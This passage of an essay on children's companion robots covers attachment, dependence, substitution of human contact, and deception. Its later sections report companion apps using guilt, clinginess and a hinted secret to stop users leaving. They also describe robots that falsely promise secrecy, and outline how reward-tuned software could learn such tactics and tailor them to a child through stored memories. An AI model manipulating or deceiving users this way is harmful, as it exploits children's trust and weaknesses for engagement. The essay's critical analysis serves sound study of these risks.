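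A few of the stories do resemble attachment. Ella, aged eight, was anxious about the dark and took Luka to her room to play stories or soft music because it made her feel that someone was there. When another family let the battery run flat, nine-year-old Ethan cried that they had killed it, and calmed down once it restarted. Ella sought comfort when she was afraid, which is one of Bowlby's signs of attachment, but a blanket can also provide that comfort. Ethan was distressed at a loss, but he had also failed to look after something, and a child might cry the same way over a dead hamster. In a third family, a parent cheered up a child, Jia, by typing messages for the robot to speak, so part of the comfort came from the parent.

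Zhao and McEwen write that children in ten of the families seemed attached to Luka as a "transitional object or attachment figure". Most of the examples fit a transitional object, such as a blanket, better than an attachment figure, such as a mother. Mira, for instance, kept the robot on a shelf with her special toys and said she liked knowing they were there. The family that no longer had Luka gave it to a younger cousin after moving to a smaller flat. Their daughter, who had stopped using it by the age of seven, did not much mind.

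The sample favours families likely to stay fond of the robot. They had volunteered through preschools and parenting networks, and Zhao and McEwen acknowledge that they were probably keener on technology than most. It is unclear how they got the robot. According to the paper, each family had recently bought one, but Zhao (2025), in *'One child called the robot "my little brother"'*, writes that the researchers placed Luka in the homes. Families who had paid for the robot would have another reason to keep it. The study also did not compare the robot with other possessions, and plenty of families would still have a child's favourite teddy bear after four years.

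These interviews are good evidence of the families' situations in 2025, partly because the researchers visited 15 of the homes and could see where the robot was and whether it was dusty. The interviews are weaker evidence of how feelings developed, because people reconstruct the past to fit the present, and the interviewers asked directly about attachment. The follow-up also included no automatic record of use. The paper gives the same family number to the household that gave Luka away and to one that had hung a name plaque above the robot, so at least one of those details belongs to a different family.

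Despite these doubts, the study shows that lasting affection for a robot doesn't require the robot to remember anything. Luka read books aloud and did not converse freely, so it built up no history of conversations with the child, yet some of the children and parents were still fond of it four years later. A conversational memory might make the affection stronger or turn it into something closer to attachment. Zhao and McEwen suggest that future robots should mention shared past experiences to maintain the bond, but they had no such robot to test. The CNRS Ethics Committee (2024), which advises France's national research organisation, has called for large, long-term studies of how social robots affect attachment in realistic conditions.

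### Are one-sided bonds dangerous?

Whatever the right name for the bond, Luka did not return it. The robotics researcher Matthias Scheutz, in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, argued that this should worry people a great deal, and even that social robots might "possibly completely destroy human societies". The argument runs roughly as follows:

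1. Robots that learn from experience and choose what to do lead people to treat them as agents.
2. Human emotions evolved among creatures that had the same emotions, so people can bond with a robot that behaves socially, whether or not it feels anything.
3. Current robots do not feel anything in return.
4. Between people, empathy and guilt normally hold a person back from exploiting a friend's affection, but nothing of the kind holds back a robot.
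5. The robot, or whoever controls it, can therefore take advantage of its owner's affection without any inner restraint.

Scheutz's example is a hacker who takes over a household robot and has it recommend products to an owner who trusts it.

The obvious reply is that one-sidedness alone does not make a bond dangerous, because children have always loved things that could not love them back. A teddy bear meets the third premise, and nobody thinks it is a danger to society. Pets are a less clear case, since a dog is plainly attached to its family in some way, but a child can adore a goldfish or a stick insect without coming to harm.

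The reply counters the idea that an unreturned bond is harmful in itself, but it doesn't address the hacker in Scheutz's example. A teddy bear can't ask for anything, and no third party can speak through it. The danger in the example is that a child is attached to a robot while somebody else controls what it says. A maker could use that control as easily as a hacker. Zhao and McEwen suggest that robots might express more "needs" as children grow, such as asking to be charged, because children who look after a robot stay engaged with it. They mean well, but a company that sells subscriptions could use the same feature to keep a child from giving the robot up.

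Scheutz proposed building robots that can process emotion and so might eventually have feelings about themselves and others. This seems to miss the problem, because a robot with feelings would be no safer if a hacker could still choose its words, and people with normal feelings of guilt have exploited their friends. Restricting what the maker or an intruder can have the robot say would deal with the example more directly. Scheutz's later work is more balanced. *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022), which Scheutz co-authored, still lists one-sided bonds among the risks, but it also counts companionship and well-being as possible benefits and looks for ways to keep them.

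The argument applies even to a robot without memory, since a child can love a robot that is wiped every night, and a hacker can speak through it. Memory makes the bond easier to exploit, because whoever controls the robot learns what the child fears and what she has asked for before.

### The old body or the old memories

Suppose that nine-year-old Ana's robot falls down the stairs. Its memories are safe on a server, but her parents can afford only one of two options. They can repair the old body and start again with an empty memory, or they can buy a new body, of a different shape and colour, and load the old memories into it. Researchers don't seem to have given children this choice in an experiment, so what follows is reasoning about what their answers would mean.

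If Ana wants the old body, the simplest explanation is that she loves it the way other children love a blanket or a Luka. It has her stickers on it and a dent from when she dropped it. She remembers what they did together and does not need the robot to remember it too. In that case, the five years of stored conversations contributed little to the bond, and the maker could have deleted them every night without weakening it.

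Choosing the old body doesn't prove that Ana saw the robot as a mere thing, though. Attachment to people also survives the loss of shared memories, at least on one side. A girl whose grandmother has dementia may go on loving her after the grandmother has forgotten her name.

If she chooses the new body, she probably values being known. The new robot will understand why the night lamp is "the guard", and she will not have to start again as a stranger. We would expect this choice if shared history has become part of what she is attached to. But she might also just want to avoid explaining everything twice. Her parents could find out by offering to load the facts about her into another brand of robot, with a different voice and manner. If she is equally happy with that, she wanted the convenience of not having to repeat herself.

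A robot's memories, unlike a grandmother's, can be copied, which gives us a way to test what Ana is attached to. Suppose the maker loads her robot's memories into two new bodies and sends one to her and the other to her cousin. If only the memories mattered to Ana, she would have lost nothing. If she feels that her cousin's robot is a fake, or that both are, then she was attached to one particular individual, which no backup can fully replace.

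She might also accept any new robot, which would suggest liking or habit, or refuse both offers because the real one is broken. Whatever she chooses in the shop, her behaviour a month later would be better evidence. Two of the four signs of attachment would be going to the robot when she wakes up frightened, and being braver on her first night at a new school camp because she has it with her. She might instead have stopped using it by then, as most of the children did with Cozmo.

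The choice would hardly arise with a robot that is wiped every night, because a new one of the same model would differ from the old one only in its scratches. A robot that keeps a history also gives the child that history to become attached to, and it can be stored outside the robot. Zhao and McEwen mention that some owners of Sony's original robot dog wanted to move its "soul" into a new unit. Part of the newer Aibo's memory is on Sony's servers, according to Literary Hub's *On what emotional attachment to robots might mean for the future*, and owners need a cloud subscription, which is free only for the first three years.

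## Dependence, and whether the robot takes the place of people

A person depends on a robot if losing it would leave them less able to cope than they were before they had it. Attachment and dependence can each exist without the other. Ana might cry for days when her robot breaks but still sleep in the dark as well as other children her age. Or she might feel little for the robot but be unable to fall asleep without its voice, just as some adults can't sleep without a fan running.

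People also rely on many things that do them no harm. Someone who loses their glasses sees no worse than if they had never owned a pair, so glasses don't create dependence in this sense. Satellite navigation sometimes does, because drivers who always use it can get worse at finding their own way, though many of them would still think it worth using. With a robot, too, it matters whether the owner would accept the loss of ability if they knew about it, and a four-year-old can't make that judgement.

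The definition needs an adjustment for children, because they become more capable every year with or without a robot. At ten, Ana will handle the dark better than she did at four, even if the robot has slowed her progress. The right comparison is with how well she would have handled it at ten without the robot. Nobody can observe that, so evidence about dependence in children has to come from comparing groups of children with and without robots.

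Dependence shows when the robot is gone, but a robot can also change how a child deals with people while she still has it. Transfer means that she carries skills or motivation over from the robot to people, for example when she practises taking turns with it and then takes turns with her cousin. Substitution means that the robot replaces human contact, for example when Ana tells it about her day and no longer tells her father.

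High engagement with a robot doesn't show whether it is helping a child get along with people or taking their place. A usage log showing that Ana talks to her robot for two hours a day would look the same whether she was practising for conversations with other children or avoiding them. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, therefore separate how much a child uses and likes a robot from how she feels, how she deals with people, and how the robot changes where the family's time and attention go. They argue that the most informative evidence comes from taking the robot away.

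### Eight weeks without the robot

Meng and colleagues recruited 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 in China. All already had Qrobot, a penguin-shaped desktop robot that answers spoken questions, tells stories and runs quizzes, including some on naming the emotions in pictures. None had used it for more than three months. A computer randomly assigned 20 families to keep the robot and 20 to put it out of the child's sight and reach for eight weeks. The researchers tested the children at the start, after four weeks and after eight weeks. At the end, they had usable data from 19 children who had kept the robot and 18 whose families had put it away.

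Parents or other guardians rated the children's social motivation (how much they seek and enjoy company), empathy and anxiety. The children also rated their own anxiety and took a test in which they judged people's feelings from pictures of their eyes. In the table, higher scores are better, except for anxiety, where they are worse.

| Measure | Kept the robot, start → end | Lost the robot, start → end | Gap at the end, d (95% confidence interval) | Better result |
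|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation (parent) | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 | 1.75 (0.99 to 2.51) | Lost the robot |
| Reading emotions (child's test) | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 | 1.08 (0.39 to 1.77) | Lost the robot |
| Empathy (parent) | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 | 0.90 (0.22 to 1.57) | Lost the robot |
| Anxiety (parent) | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 | 0.92 (0.24 to 1.59) | Kept the robot |
| Anxiety (child) | 64.0 → 40.2 | 69.2 → 68.8 | 2.30 (1.47 to 3.13) | Kept the robot |

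All five gaps are statistically significant and, by the usual convention, large. Children who kept the robot became calmer, while those who lost it became more interested in people and better at understanding them. Difficulty using the robot can't explain the weaker social results, since the children who kept Qrobot rated its ease of use at 98 out of 100 on average.

The parents' accounts were consistent with the scores. One boy who kept the robot could answer its questions about emotions correctly but seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried. Another retreated to a corner with it when guests came. From the third week without the robot, one child began bringing picture books to his mother and asking her to read. But parents also saw the robot calm their children. One said their son used to scream for over half an hour when upset but now settled in about twenty minutes.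 Anxiety is a serious problem for many autistic children, and Meng and colleagues count the relief as a benefit in its own right.

The trial was designed to test transfer, but it also gives some evidence about dependence. The children who lost the robot did not become more anxious, by their own account or their parents'. One asked where it had gone and adapted after about a week. So there was no sign that up to three months with Qrobot had left children unable to cope without it. However, the trial has no measurements from before the robot arrived, and three months is short compared with Ana's childhood.

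The same result makes the calming effect harder to explain. If the robot had been keeping the children calm, removing it should have made them more anxious. Nothing had changed for the children who kept it, yet their self-rated anxiety scores fell by more than a third in eight weeks. The benefit may build up slowly and outlast the robot. Or some of the fall may come from how young children answer questionnaires. A researcher had to read the questions aloud to 28 of the 40, and Meng and colleagues treat the children's ratings with caution.

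### What else could explain the trial

The parents knew which group they were in and supplied two of the three social measures, so their expectations could have biased the results. A parent who has put a robot in a cupboard to see whether her son turns to people will notice when he does. General optimism does not explain the results well, because parents who saw improvement everywhere would presumably have reported less anxiety too. The best evidence against biased reporting is the test with the pictures of eyes, which the children took themselves and which gave a result in the same direction. Repeating a test usually raises scores, but both groups took it equally often.

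A harder problem is that other activities replaced the robot. Of the 18 families who lost it, 11 said that parents did more with the child, such as reading or going outdoors, and 9 reported more tablet or television time. The trial compared time with a robot to a mixture of time with parents and time on screens. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that such shifts are part of a robot's effect on a home. That is fair if the question is whether a family should own one, but the trial doesn't show whether talking to the robot held the children back or whether their parents did less with them while it was there. A third group, in which families kept the robot and parents also read with the child every day, would help to separate these two explanations.

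Qrobot keeps no usage logs, so nobody knows how long the children talked to it or what about. Of the 19 parents who kept it, 16 reported daily or nearly daily use. The groups also differed at the start. The children who lost the robot had a longer history of autism, 20.8 months on average against 15.2, and may have had more treatment. Adjusting for this and for age left the main results almost unchanged, but such an adjustment is less reliable with so few children.

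Despite these doubts, the trial is the best evidence so far that a robot can make a child calmer while her interest in people lags behind. It is much weaker evidence that the robot alone caused the lag, and it provides no evidence about children who aren't autistic.

### When a parent joins in

An earlier home study, *Improving social skills in children with ASD* (Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues, 2018), found that skills practised with a robot could carry over to people. For a month, 12 autistic children aged 6 to 12 had a prototype of the tabletop robot Jibo at home. They spent up to half an hour a day playing games with the robot and a parent or grandparent. In one game, the child built a rocket on a screen while the adult looked away, then had to describe it well enough for the adult to build the same one. The robot encouraged both players, kept time and made eye contact with them.

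A researcher tested each child's joint attention, the ability to share a focus with someone else, for instance by following their gaze. The robot took no part in these tests. The average score was 16.9 a month before the robot sessions began and 15.7 on the first day. It rose significantly during the month, to 20.9 on the last day (p = 0.001). Thirty days after the robot had left, the average was 18.2, so about half of the gain remained, but this score was not significantly above the first-day level (p = 0.083).

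Only nine children had usable scores, so the statistical test could easily have missed a lasting gain. The study could also have overstated the robot's benefit, because it had no separate control group and the children took the same assessment four times. Scassellati and colleagues call the study a pilot and ask for randomised trials.

Unlike with Qrobot, an adult took part in every session, and the child could not win the rocket game without talking to that adult. But each child also got nearly eleven hours of structured play with a family member over the month. In the withdrawal trial, too, the children who improved with people were in the group where many parents had started doing more with their children. Both results fit the idea that children get better at dealing with people when an attentive adult spends more time with them. The robot may still have helped by getting busy families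 to sit down together 23 times in a month.

Newer work uses robots this way deliberately. In a study of robots as "conversational catalysts", Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 71 families read together at home with a robot that only listened in some families and joined in with others. Parents and children had better conversations when the robot joined in. Parents who weren't native English speakers gained more from a robot that switched strategies, while native speakers gained more from one that kept to a fixed strategy. Every family had a robot, so the study didn't test whether an active robot is better than none.

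Xu, Kirkorian and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities*, tried something similar with ten families for a week. Their robot asked children about the school day while parents joined in or listened from nearby. The families found it useful for learning about the children's day and for taking over morning reminders. Most of the households were well off, and a week is too short to tell whether the conversations would continue once the robot became boring.

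Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case for benefit in *Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children's Social and Emotional Development*. They combined 66 studies with 3,468 participants and found a small-to-moderate positive effect. Only the robot's role, such as tutor or companion, made a significant difference to it. This is good reason to think that robots can help with particular tasks. It is weaker evidence that the benefits carry over to children's dealings with people, because the outcomes also include problem-solving, self-confidence and positive feelings. A child who feels happier with a robot in the classroom would add to the positive effect even if she still plays alone at break.

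### Robot nannies and artificial intimacy

The worry about substitution is older than robots that can hold a conversation. In 2010 Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey, computer scientists at the University of Sheffield, published an article on what they called the crying shame of robot nannies. Their central argument goes roughly like this:

1. Companies are developing robots that can watch and entertain children, and busy parents will be tempted to leave children with them for longer and longer.
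2. Small children easily come to believe that such a robot cares about them.
3. A robot cannot respond to a small child with the sensitivity of a good human carer.
4. Children who get too little sensitive care from people are at risk of lasting attachment disorders.
5. Handing over most of a child's care to a robot could therefore do serious psychological harm.

The argument is strongest against near-total robot care. Much of what psychologists know about severe attachment disorders comes from neglected children, including those in orphanages with far too few adults. Ana's situation is very different, because she has two parents and talks to a robot before dinner.

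Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, replied that robot nannies probably wouldn't do much psychological damage. On this view, we should compare the robot with the care children actually get, not with an ideal parent who is always available. Children have grown up with servants, older siblings and hours of television, and most have coped. A robot that fills part of the day for a child with a loving family need not be worse than these.

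The two sides disagree mainly about how much time the robot will take up and how people would otherwise spend it. Neither side could have measured this in 2010, because there were no conversational household robots. Evidence from the withdrawal trial is limited and mixed. After the robot was removed, some children spent more time with their parents, some watched more television, and some may have done both.

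Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that even partial use can do damage. Her 2026 book *Artificial Intimacy* is mainly about people who talk to chatbots. In the interview *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are* (Hayes, 2026), Turkle argues that a machine's pretended empathy becomes "empathy enough" for many people, who then start to fault friends and relatives for being less supportive than the machine. By this argument, a child who spends only half an hour a day with a robot that never gets bored or cross could come to expect the same of her friends.

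In a remark quoted in MIT News' *Getting too close to an AI chatbot?*, Turkle also says that children build an inner life by taking in the people around them, and that with a chatbot "there is nothing to bring inside". This claim is harder to test, and children also seem to take in characters from books, who can't care about them. A robot might supply some of what a child needs if that is a pattern of kind and reliable behaviour, but not if she needs to matter to someone. Turkle clearly believes that she needs to matter to someone, and the trials described above don't settle the question.

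Michigan Public's *'The Trojan Teddy Bear'* (2026), a July article from the broadcaster NPR, reports the concerns of Dana Suskind, a paediatric surgeon at the University of Chicago who founded a research centre on early brain development. Suskind starts from the psychologist Patricia Kuhl's "social gate" hypothesis, which holds that children's brains are primed to learn through social interaction. Babies learn language much better from a live person than from a screen, but Suskind thinks that a conversational machine, unlike television, can open this gate. That would make it a powerful teacher, and also a way for a company with its own interests to shape a small child. Suskind also worries that an endlessly patient machine gives children few of the misunderstandings and quarrels that teach resilience when people repair them.

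Suskind compares AI companions to an early infant formula made by the nineteenth-century chemist Justus von Liebig. When a French physician tested it on four newborns, all of them died within days. The comparison is a strong argument for testing AI companions before selling them, but it doesn't show that no substitute can work, since modern formula feeds millions of healthy babies.

Suskind accepts that AI might tutor some children and save parents time, but fears that human attention could become a luxury. Axios' *Human attention is childhood's next digital divide* (2026) points out that parents with several jobs or no childcare can't always offer a childhood without AI. The children most likely to spend long hours with a robot are those with the fewest alternatives. They include children living apart from their parents, to whom UBTECH plans to donate its humanoids. These children have the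 most to lose if the robot becomes an excuse for not finding a person to spend time with them. But if no one can be found, they may just watch television instead when the robot is taken away.

### AI toys in the playroom

The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a 2026 study of 14 young children at London children's centres. Researchers filmed the children playing with Gabbo, a talking soft toy that runs on a language model, and then interviewed each child and a parent. Children hugged and kissed the toy and said they loved it. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, called itself a happy little bot and suggested keeping the fun going.

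Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, worries that children may take their feelings to a toy instead of a grown-up and get comfort from neither. That would be the worst form of substitution, because the toy would replace human contact without helping the child. The study shows that the toy can fail to comfort a child, but a longer study would be needed to find out whether children then stop going to adults.

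One of Gabbo's technical faults could encourage children to use it in place of people. The toy mistook parents' voices for the child's and worked poorly when several people played together, so it probably works best with a child who is alone. In Scassellati's study, by contrast, children used the robot with other people. A robot for families would need to tell voices apart and stay quiet while people talk to each other.

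These toys can also be hard to get along with. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, gave three toys from the same maker to eight children aged 6 to 11. The children were curious at first and treated the toys as social beings. When the toys misunderstood them or behaved oddly, the children began to test and provoke them. So Turkle's and Suskind's worry about machines that are too easy to get along with applies better to the robots that makers hope to build than to these toys. Children are unlikely to learn much from the current friction, though, because they can't patch up a quarrel that the toy hasn't detected.

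Children can also play with an AI toy together. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* describes two children aged 5 and 6 who together named a talking toy Gremmy, tied a bow round its ear and put it to bed beside their stuffed animals. All of these observations are brief, though, and The Hastings Center's *AI Toy Story* states that there are no studies of the toys' long-term impact on children.

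### Would the nightly-wiped robot be safer?

The worry that a robot will take the place of people would remain even if it forgot everything each night. Meng and colleagues describe no memory of past conversations in Qrobot, yet the children who kept it showed less interest in people than those who lost it. A robot doesn't need to remember a child to be patient, available at any hour and easier to get along with than a classmate, and the Sharkeys' argument doesn't depend on memory either.

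Memory could make a robot take the place of people for longer. Most children in the Cozmo project had stopped using the robot regularly within eight weeks. Such boredom protects children, because a robot they don't use can't replace anyone. References to shared history slowed the loss of closeness in the study with the robot Hero. If memory keeps Ana talking to her robot for years instead of weeks, any effect on her friendships has years to build up. People would also have to compete with a robot that already knows the background to what she says. A new girl at school doesn't know why Ana calls her lamp "the guard", and finding out would help the two become friends.

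Memory also seems to make dependence more likely. Suppose Ana has worked through every quarrel since she was six with a robot that knows everyone involved. If it breaks when she is thirteen, she loses both the robot and her usual way of thinking about her friends. With the robot whose memory is wiped every night, she would have had to explain the situation afresh each time, which is tiresome but also practice in explaining herself.

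But some ways of helping transfer require the robot to have memory. Meng and colleagues propose that robots end activities by sending the child to a person, and that families check each week whether she has used a skill with somebody. A robot that remembers could ask Ana whether she ever told her father about the quarrel. If she had mentioned no other child for a month, it could suggest inviting one. The robot wiped every night could send her to her father every evening but would keep no record of whether she went. Memory therefore helps with whichever aim the designer has chosen, and a maker who earns money from hours of use has a reason to choose the wrong aim of keeping the child with the robot.

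### A study that could last a childhood

A serious test would have to compare children who grow up with a robot that remembers them, children whose robot has its memory wiped every night, and children with no robot. Following families who buy robots would mislead, because lonely children or overworked parents may be more likely to want one. Assigning robots at random would solve that problem, but if only three in ten children keep using theirs, as with Cozmo, those who stop will dilute any effect.

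A better plan would enrol children who still use a robot after three months and randomly assign them to keep the robot with its memory intact, keep it but have its memory wiped nightly, or give it up. This extends the design of Meng and colleagues, whose safeguards would matter even more here. They told parents to watch for lasting distress, such as weeks of bad sleep, and let families pause or leave the trial.

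The researchers would need to measure how the children deal with people when no robot is present. Observers who don't know which group a child is in could rate filmed play with an unfamiliar child, and classmates could name their friends. Short diaries and automatic logs would show what the robot displaces. To detect dependence, the researchers could ask all the families with robots to put them away for two weeks each year, and see whether their children cope as well as those in the group without a robot. An attached child may miss the robot but still manage, whereas a dependent child would manage less well than children her age who gave theirs up years ago.

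Such a study would be large. For the usual 5 percent significance threshold and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of children needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For a small effect of d = 0.2, this gives 392 children per group. If a third of the families drop out over the years, each group must start with nearly 600. Groups of 18 or 19, as in the withdrawal trial, can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 or more. Without the three-month filter, the average effect would shrink from 0.2 to 0.06 if three in ten children kept using the robot and only they were affected. The study would then need more than 4,300 children per group, before allowing for dropout.

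The study would also be slow. A child who joined at four in 2027 would turn eighteen in 2041, when no 2027 robot is likely to still be on sale. The researchers could publish results every two years and recruit a new group of four-year-olds whenever the technology changes much. The comparison between remembering and forgetting would stay useful longer than a verdict on any one product, since future robots will also have to remember or forget.

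## Deception and manipulation by a robot that knows the child

Even a study that followed children to eighteen could miss the harm of deception or manipulation, because a child might grow up sociable and calm with a robot that had misled her for years or steered her choices without her noticing. Deception means causing a false belief. With a companion robot, the false beliefs are mostly about what it feels, what it knows and what happens to the things it hears.

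Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* sorts robotic deception by what the misleading signal is about. A robot can mislead someone about the outside world, suggest a feeling or ability it lacks ("superficial state deception"), or conceal an ability it has ("hidden state deception"). The signal must also serve a further purpose, the robot's or someone else's, so an innocent mistake doesn't count.

Suppose the robot tells Ana, "I remember your birthday." If its database has the wrong date, that is just a mistake. If the robot falsely added that all her friends were getting a new outfit for their robots, it would be deceiving her about the world. The word "remember" can also mislead. A small child may think the robot has been at one of her birthdays when it has only stored a date her father typed into an app.

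"I missed you" suggests a feeling that the robot, as far as anyone knows, doesn't have. A robot whose memory is wiped every night could say it too. It would have even less justification, because it would have no record that Ana had been away.

A robot that tells a child "This stays between us" conceals its ability to share what she says if it sends the conversation to a company's server or puts a summary in her parents' app. Danaher describes a similar case, in which a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording. Many children would probably believe the promise, because at least half of each age group in the Robovie experiment thought they could trust that robot with a secret.

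### Feigned affection

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the classic objection to feigned affection in a 2002 article on robot dogs. He argued that owners can benefit much from such a pet only if they believe, at some level, that it cares about them. Since it doesn't, they are deluding themselves, and people have at least a weak duty to see the world as it is. Makers who encourage the delusion therefore act wrongly, even if it makes owners happier. A four-year-old can hardly have such a duty, so in Ana's case the blame would fall on the adults who built or bought the robot. In WHYY's *Be wary of robot emotions; ‘simulated love is never love’*, Turkle similarly says that simulated thinking might be thinking, "but simulated feeling is never feeling".

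Danaher disagrees, arguing that "I missed you" is usually not deceptive at all. Nobody can look into another mind, so we judge whether our friends care about us by how they behave, and Danaher thinks we should judge a robot the same way. On this view, having a normal brain is not a better test, because some people lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave like anyone else, and we don't doubt their feelings. If a robot's caring behaviour is complete and consistent, its owner may treat the care as real. This is a claim about evidence, and it leaves open what, if anything, goes on inside the robot.

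The argument is weaker when the behaviour was designed to convince us of a feeling. A dog that whines at the door isn't following a script, but a robot may be. A designer can also go well beyond a script. *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes Auri, a chat companion that 96 people aged 18 to 26 used for 21 days. Auri keeps running scores for its energy, mood and arousal, and updates them from its history with the user. The scores affect what it does next and the tone it takes. In a system like this, "I missed you" could reflect a score that really had dropped while the user was away. But a designer decides how fast the score drops, and could choose whatever rate brings users back soonest. Auri's designers evidently saw some danger, since they added a check for signs of over-dependence.

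Another reply to Sparrow is that people aren't fooled because they are only playing along, as Clark argued. In *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2017) proposes understanding speaking machines in terms of stage magic and performance, and people who go to a magic show don't usually feel wronged by the tricks. Adults can be moved by a robot without being fooled. WHYY quotes an owner of the robot Jibo who had found it annoying but was heartbroken when it announced that its servers would shut down.

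This reply works better for dolls than for robots. Severson's research, described earlier, suggests that children who say a robot has feelings may really believe it. A child playing with a doll also makes up both sides of the conversation, whereas a company designs the robot's side. Ana's robot began performing before she was old enough to recognise that it was a performance. "I missed you" may well deceive her when she is four. It probably won't when she is fourteen if somebody has explained how the robot works, though it may still affect her.

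### Concealment as betrayal

Danaher judges hidden abilities much more harshly than feigned feelings, partly because of shared history. Danaher borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as buying something in a shop, and thick ones, such as friendship and family. A shared past, a sense of belonging and shared meaning help hold thick relations together. People in thick relations owe each other loyalty, so secretly working against the other person, usually with a third party, is a betrayal. After ten years, Ana and her robot would have a long shared past, and the third party would be the company that listens in. If the robot forgot her every night, hiding its abilities would still be wrong, but more like hiding a camera in a shop.

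Danaher thinks that critics who regard the robot's affection as fake can't easily explain why this is worse than ordinary spying. But they can say that the company betrayed Ana, whether or not the robot is capable of betrayal. The company sold her family a confidant, encouraged her to trust the robot for ten years and then took advantage of her trust.

### What makes influence manipulative

In a widely used 2019 analysis of online manipulation, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator exploits a weakness in how a person makes decisions to steer her choice without her noticing. A persuader, by contrast, openly gives her reasons that she can weigh and reject.

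Suppose Ana, who is eight, doesn't want to go to the dentist. The robot could persuade her by explaining that a small hole is easier to fix than a big one. It could teach her by using a model tooth to show how decay spreads, which would leave her better able to judge for herself. It could comfort her by playing her favourite song in the waiting room. The song would work on her feelings without giving reasons, but she would know what it was for. The robot would be manipulating her if it said it would be sad all day unless she went, and chose those words because its records show that she can't bear to upset anyone. Its aim is equally good in all four cases, so a good aim doesn't rule out manipulation.

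However, this definition misses manipulation that is mostly in the open. Most people would call a parent's "after all I've done for you" manipulative, even though the parent isn't hiding much. A better definition is that influence is manipulative if it works by exploiting a weakness or by staying hidden, rather than by giving reasons.

### Companion apps and goodbyes

The best evidence of manipulation by artificial companions concerns apps, not robots. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model play the user in 200 conversations with each of six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. Five of the apps responded to 374 of the 1,000 goodbyes with guilt, the hint of a secret or other tactics to keep the user talking. The share ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion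 called Flourish, never did this, so companion apps don't have to work this way. The researchers started each test with a new profile, conversation or character, so the apps had no shared history to draw on.

They then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a ready-made goodbye and received one of six replies at random. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 adults only read a goodbye and a reply, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

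| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100, separate experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer first | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
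| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that the tactics raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though the averages in the table work out to nearly 16. But even the most effective reply kept people for less than a minute and a half longer. The researchers classified 250 of the conversations that continued. Users repeated that they wanted to leave in three quarters of them and replied politely in 43 percent, so some of the extra messages were sent out of politeness.

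Participants stayed partly out of curiosity and anger, but not out of enjoyment or guilt. A further experiment with 1,160 adults found that the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so manipulation doesn't require a long relationship, though this gives little evidence of what a long one would add. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to play no part, because it usually arises between people who are already close. It could play a part with Ana, who would have known her robot for years.

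The last column of the table is the most worrying. People disliked the clingy replies and would consider quitting over them, but the hint put them off no more than a neutral goodbye did. A company that removed whatever customers complained about would therefore keep the most effective tactic. All the participants were adults, and the researchers list effects on adolescents as an open question.

### How a stored history gives leverage

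De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether developers wrote these tactics into the apps or whether they emerged from training. They could easily emerge without anyone intending it. Suppose that a company lets software choose among the six replies and rewards it for the number of messages that follow. Going by the averages and spreads in the experiment, about 50 trials of each reply would put the hint three standard errors ahead of the runner-up. With a few thousand robots in homes, the company would have the necessary 300 goodbyes in an evening. If the software then used the hint nine times out of ten and otherwise picked a reply at random, the average number of messages after a goodbye would be

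0.9 × 3.60 + 0.1 × 1.47 ≈ 3.4

instead of 0.23. Nobody at the company would have had to decide to manipulate anyone.

This procedure finds what works on people in general, and the company could install the result even in a robot whose memory is wiped nightly. A stored history also makes it possible to find out what works on Ana:

1. The software looks for what moves her. Its records might show that she stays longer when her grandmother or an unfinished story comes up.
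2. It picks the moment. She may be easier to keep when she is tired, or on days when she has mentioned a quarrel.
3. It measures the result, such as how many minutes she stayed.
4. It uses whatever worked more often, and keeps testing variations.

To test which of two appeals works better on Ana, a robot has to remember her from one evening to the next. A single child provides little data per day but a lot over a childhood. At one trial per evening, the sample-size formula in the previous section gives 63 trials of each appeal to detect a medium difference (d = 0.5), or about four months in total. A small difference (d = 0.2) requires 392 trials of each, or a little over two years. Ana would change in that time, which limits how finely anyone could tune the appeals.

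The robot head Kim already ranks memories with a formula that favours those that carry strong emotion and that the system has used often. To make it a tool for keeping a child talking, a developer would largely just need to add a term for how long she talked after each memory came up.

### Whether children go along with a robot

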